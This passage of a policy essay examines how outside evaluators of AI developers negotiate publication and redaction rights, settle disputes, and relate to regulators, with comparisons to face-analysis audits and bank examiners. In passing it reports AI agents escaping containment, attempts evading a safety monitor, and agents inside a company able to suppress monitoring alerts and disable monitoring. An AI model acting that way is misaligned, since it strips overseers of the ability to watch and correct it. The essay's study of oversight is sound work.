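| A new architectural feature caused 60 of the misses | Needs approval | Anthropic can probably remove the description, and the evaluator can dispute the cut | OpenAI can ask to remove the description, and the evaluator can explain what readers lose |
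| Managers had known since June | Needs approval | The evaluator can probably publish it as a finding about the company's practices | The evaluator needs an attestation from OpenAI or independent evidence |

If the evaluator explains the redaction well, reports under Anthropic's top tier and under Apollo's terms could be about equally informative about the cause. The evaluator might write, "We know why most of these attempts escaped the monitor. The company has removed the explanation from this report, but it leads us to expect the same failure in the company's next model." Readers would learn that the problem was likely to return without learning how the feature works. If the evaluator could say only that the company had made redactions, readers would probably assume that some harmless technical detail was missing.

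The rules differ more on publishing what the managers knew. Reuters' account of METR's terms mentions no special restriction on what employees say, although Anthropic could remove legally privileged material, such as a manager's discussion of the problem with a company lawyer. Apollo would have to leave June out unless OpenAI or a written record confirmed the engineer's account.

OpenAI's promise not to request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable is valuable but hard to enforce, because a passage can be both unfavourable and confidential. For example, OpenAI could argue that attackers would learn from the miss rate how often they could expect to succeed. The evaluator could offer to publish "about a third" instead of the exact number, which would protect nearly as much as removing the figure while still giving readers nearly all the information.

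### The negotiations of October 2026

Before either company settled these terms, both had publicly promised evaluators freedom to publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI called for "editorial independence". But both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of them told Reuters that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

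The companies' main worry was that evaluators working in their offices might carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposed measure was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators as they worked. This would help detect copying but would do little about what evaluators remembered. Well before any report, the company would also learn which problems the evaluators had noticed.

Anthropic replied that the claim did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

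The account relies on anonymous sources, who may have wanted to put pressure on the companies, but much of it could still be true given the companies' replies. Anthropic denied only that the description fitted all of its discussions, and it confirmed that it wanted approval over new evaluators' reports. OpenAI's denial was about approval of the full text, but a power to remove any passage it considered confidential could still give it significant control. The claim that Anthropic changed its position is also consistent with the terms it announced a week later.

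On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Reuters reported Anthropic's agreement with METR the next day. The two must already have been negotiating, so the proposal is unlikely to have caused the agreement. It may have been aimed at other developers. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, announced a month later, largely meet METR's request for openness about limits, since Apollo can list the questions it could not assess. They fall short on private interviews because of the approved list of employees.

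Even an evaluator with complete freedom to publish may hold back. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR said it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in the Frontier Risk Report because it needed good relations with companies. The companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not tell readers about all of these cuts.

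METR and Redwood described similar pressure when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing important to their conclusions was lost apart from the redacted information. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had influenced their drafting and redactions. That worry is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether mild wording reflects the evidence or the evaluator's tact. Keeping the first draft and having a colleague outside the project compare it with the final text would give some protection.

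### What naming companies achieved

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru named the companies whose face-analysis software they audited, and sent them the results before publication, giving them a chance to respond. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but misclassified between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

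Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
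| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. IBM and Microsoft responded to the researchers and said they were working on the problem. IBM also published its own test, on a similar set of faces, which gave an error rate of 3.5%, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini later measured. Amazon disputed the results for its product. It said the researchers had used an outdated version, and that a test of face analysis could not show how accurately its software recognised individuals, which is a different task.

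The comparison suggests that naming companies worked, but it covers only five of them. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may also have been improving, and the three named companies may already have been preparing better products. The companies also knew which benchmark the researchers had used and could have focused on improving their scores on it. Even so, improvements this large in seven months are hard to explain without the publicity.

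Face analysis was also an easier problem than many in AI safety. A company could collect more photographs of darker-skinned women and measure the improvement, while a developer that learns its model deceives people in rare situations may not know how to start fixing it. Raji and Buolamwini could repeat their test without any company's permission because they could use the products as ordinary customers, but an embedded evaluator can't return to an internal system without an invitation. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired all the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published. An agreement could let evaluators return for a few days after the repairs and publish what they find.

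## Settling disputes the two sides cannot settle themselves

A contract may let a developer remove confidential passages from a report without saying who decides what is confidential. If the developer thinks a failure rate would help attackers and the evaluator thinks it is merely embarrassing, more discussion may not settle it. Either side can then involve someone else. The routes lower in the table can generally force more from a developer but do more harm to the working relationship.

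| Route | Who can start it | What it can compel | Cost to the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named senior contact | Either side | Only what that person can order inside the company | Small |
| Dispute procedure in the contract | Either side | Whatever the contract says; a court can enforce a binding decision | Moderate, since both sides must argue their case |
| Neutral coordinator | Either side, or an uninvited researcher | Nothing, though it may be free to publish | Small to moderate |
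| Public protest or withdrawal | The evaluator | Nothing directly | High; the evaluator may lose its access |
| Regulator | The regulator, sometimes after a complaint | Documents, testimony and sometimes fines | High, because the company's lawyers take over |
| Court | A party to the contract, or a state | Evidence, damages and orders to change conduct | Usually the end of cooperation |

### Private routes

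A senior contact needs the authority to overrule the objecting department. An engineering manager can't waive a lawyer's objection, so the evaluator may need the name of an executive to whom both report. The two sides can agree on that person more easily before a dispute starts. After the breaches of summer 2026, OpenAI promised clearer procedures for escalating incidents in outside tests.

At OpenAI, an evaluator could also try going above the executives. When the company restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that kept safety decisions under the control of its nonprofit parent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors these commitments, says they cover decisions such as how quickly to resume training a model after an incident. It also sees early signs that the nonprofit is exercising too little oversight.

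Contracts can give evaluators less protection than informal understandings suggest. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on the informal understanding that the company would check the report only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of that check. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR (2026) warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

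OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research includes a written promise not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News. However, Apollo's summary of the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, names no outsider to decide whether OpenAI has kept that promise. If the two disagree, Apollo's main remedy is to tell its readers about the disagreement.

A contract between a developer and an evaluator could name someone to settle disputes. When a party to an American lawsuit claims that a document is secret, the judge can read it privately or appoint someone else to do so. The developer and evaluator could similarly choose a retired judge and a technical adviser, who would read disputed passages on a company laptop and rule within ten working days.

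The two sides would also have to agree on what happens if no ruling arrives in time. If the disputed passage stays out of the report, the developer benefits from delay, and the model may launch in the meantime. Publishing the passage automatically would give the developer a reason to hurry but would be dangerous for a working jailbreak, so the contract could exempt details that would directly help an attacker.

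Neutral coordinators are better established for flaws than for evaluations. The CERT Coordination Center can't order a software company to fix a flaw, but its publication deadline gives the company a reason to do so. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have the expertise to mediate between AI developers and evaluators. But they also test models with the developers' permission, so they may not want to antagonise a developer. OpenAI has offered to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve testing practices. Such meetings could produce common rules, but OpenAI could not be a neutral party in its own disputes.

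### Protest and withdrawal

An evaluator that protests publicly risks losing access, and if it withdraws, the public may learn less. Mother Jones reported that in October METR proposed studying unreleased models with roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI agreed to something narrower. If METR had refused, it would not have examined the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI might have found a less demanding evaluator.

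Evaluators would have more influence if several refused the same terms, and the September open letter on embedding evaluators gives them a common set of conditions to cite. But a formal agreement among competing evaluators to boycott a developer might break competition law, so they would need legal advice first. It would be safer for each evaluator to publish its own minimum terms and decide alone whether to accept an offer.

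### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

Regulators can compel a developer to hand over evidence that an outside evaluator can only request. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. He sued the company on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

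The complaint says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. If the complaint is accurate, the state learned less in about two months than METR and Redwood did in six days as invited guests. The lawsuit gives the state more power to get information, since it can question employees under oath and ask the judge to order the release of documents, but this could take years.

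Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Both sides cite earlier disclosures. OpenAI points to the independent report on the incident as evidence of its openness, and Bonta points to OpenAI's own announcement that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

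Publishing less can fail to protect a company, though its lawyer might conclude that it is safer. The complaint also criticises OpenAI for a lack of transparency. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that developers disclosed some escapes by AI agents only after independent researchers had discovered them.

The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, also has an inquiry into AI developers. The commission can demand internal documents, but federal law forbids it to publish trade secrets. The inquiry may therefore add little to what outside evaluators know unless it leads to a public report or a court case.

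### What the law can change

When talks between a developer and an evaluator fail, a law requiring evaluation makes it illegal or expensive for the developer to release the model unevaluated. But the developer may still be able to find a more lenient evaluator, and the evaluator may see too little to reach a sound judgement.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for a developer to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless they show that the model is similar to one already established as safe enough, or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

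The developer picks the evaluator and must justify its choice to the EU's AI Office. The office also receives the developer's report on the model and any available reports by the evaluators, but the public may get only a summary. Evaluators need enough access for the risk they are studying, but the two sides can still argue over the details.

The code gives more protection to outside researchers who receive access for monitoring a model after its release. A developer may not retaliate against them for good-faith testing or publication if they follow certain rules. The developer's disclosure procedure may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A researcher could point to that limit instead of bargaining over each extension.

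Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit the European code and California's law, which gives outsiders specific claims to check.

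A bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Its sponsors want uniform national rules on audits and incident reporting instead of laws that vary by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Legislators were still debating the proposal for independent audits in mid-November.

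Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a critical commentary, describes two levels of scrutiny. Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an annual independent audit of whether they followed it. Very large developers would also hire a licensed organisation to judge continually whether the plan was good enough, including for models used only internally. This second level covers companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The licensed organisations would have a harder job than the auditors, because the science of judging such plans is unsettled.

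A very large developer would apparently choose its own verifier, but only from organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, says the government could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable. Officials would need to see at least some of that work to decide. A verifier would then have a reason to be strict even if it feared losing its client.

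Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws, so Congress might override the audit provision before these audits become routine.

Two California bills from 2025 address the supply and conduct of auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, restrict their conflicts of interest and let people report their misconduct. Neither bill became law that year. SB 53 did, and it requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any.

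The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but nobody can enforce it. CNBC reports that the accord and the companies' pledges left open who would pay evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to. President Trump praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing". The accord has had some influence, since ITPro reports that OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. But if OpenAI refused an evaluator, the evaluator could do no more than remind the company of those commitments.

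### The argument over compulsion

Supporters of mandatory audits worry that a developer can withdraw voluntary access when the findings are damaging. Experts told Reuters that without legislation or agreed standards, developers could dictate how outsiders examine them. The possibility of losing access can affect evaluators' work even if they keep it, as METR and Redwood acknowledged about their report on the Hugging Face incident.

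Mandatory audits could also help a developer that wants to be careful. The Chinese engineer's company, which aimed to be "the second least" compliant, would have less reason to do so if every competitor faced the same test. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support may reflect both concern about safety and a wish to impose the same costs on its rivals.

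Opponents reply that compulsory audits can become a formality, and the false readings in Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits support this. But in an experiment there, new rules for the auditors removed most of the false reports, so the case is better evidence for careful rules than for leaving audits voluntary.

Amuse on X worries more about a shortage of licensed verifiers. With few verifiers, a developer might wait months for an appointment, and large companies could bear that delay more easily than new ones. The bill's revenue and spending thresholds exempt small developers from the verification requirement. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the market's capacity and barriers to entry every year. These provisions reduce the problem, but the annual study would not itself increase the number of verifiers.

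Others think the bill does too little. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government agencies to review the most advanced models because he considers third-party audits insufficient. Fathom wants officials to be able to press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Anthropic discovered its January breach late, from saved transcripts, which supports the point about records.

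Compulsion may also make staff defensive, especially if prosecutors can use their candid answers. Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly reduce penalties for problems a company volunteers to its auditor, while keeping full penalties for concealment.

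### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom American regulators place in large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps teams of examiners at the biggest national banks throughout the year. The examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records. The bank pays the OCC under a published fee schedule, but it can't dismiss examiners whose conclusions it dislikes.

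More supervision seems to make banks safer. Economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared banks that got extra attention because they were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks in other districts. The banks under closer supervision had less risky loans and more stable earnings, but did not grow more slowly or make less profit. The study measured supervision in general, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from having examiners inside the building.

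The effect of a legal duty to submit to examination can also vary considerably with the examiner. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied banks that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did.

Examiners have also missed or failed to correct serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, although the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information out of its reports, and that the OCC had not followed up on repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

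Long contact can make examiners deferential too. In a review the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis, the banking scholar David Beim found that its staff were often reluctant to challenge the banks they supervised. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding whose account was true.

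Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks are examined by bigger teams with rotating staff and decades of established process. In 2012, JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees and one OCC examiner for every 4,000 of them. At that ratio, six evaluators would be enough for a company of 24,000, so team size alone is not a decisive objection. Krell's point about process is stronger, because METR's team has to design many of its tests while carrying them out.

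Bank examiners report mainly to the regulator, and the law generally forbids a bank to publish their findings. This confidentiality makes it easier for banks to hand over sensitive information but prevents the public from judging the examiners' work. METR publishes its conclusions, but no rule requires a regulator to receive what Anthropic removes. A law could require evaluators to send a complete report to an agency and publish a redacted one, so that officials could read the disputed passages and decide whether the developer had a good reason to remove them.
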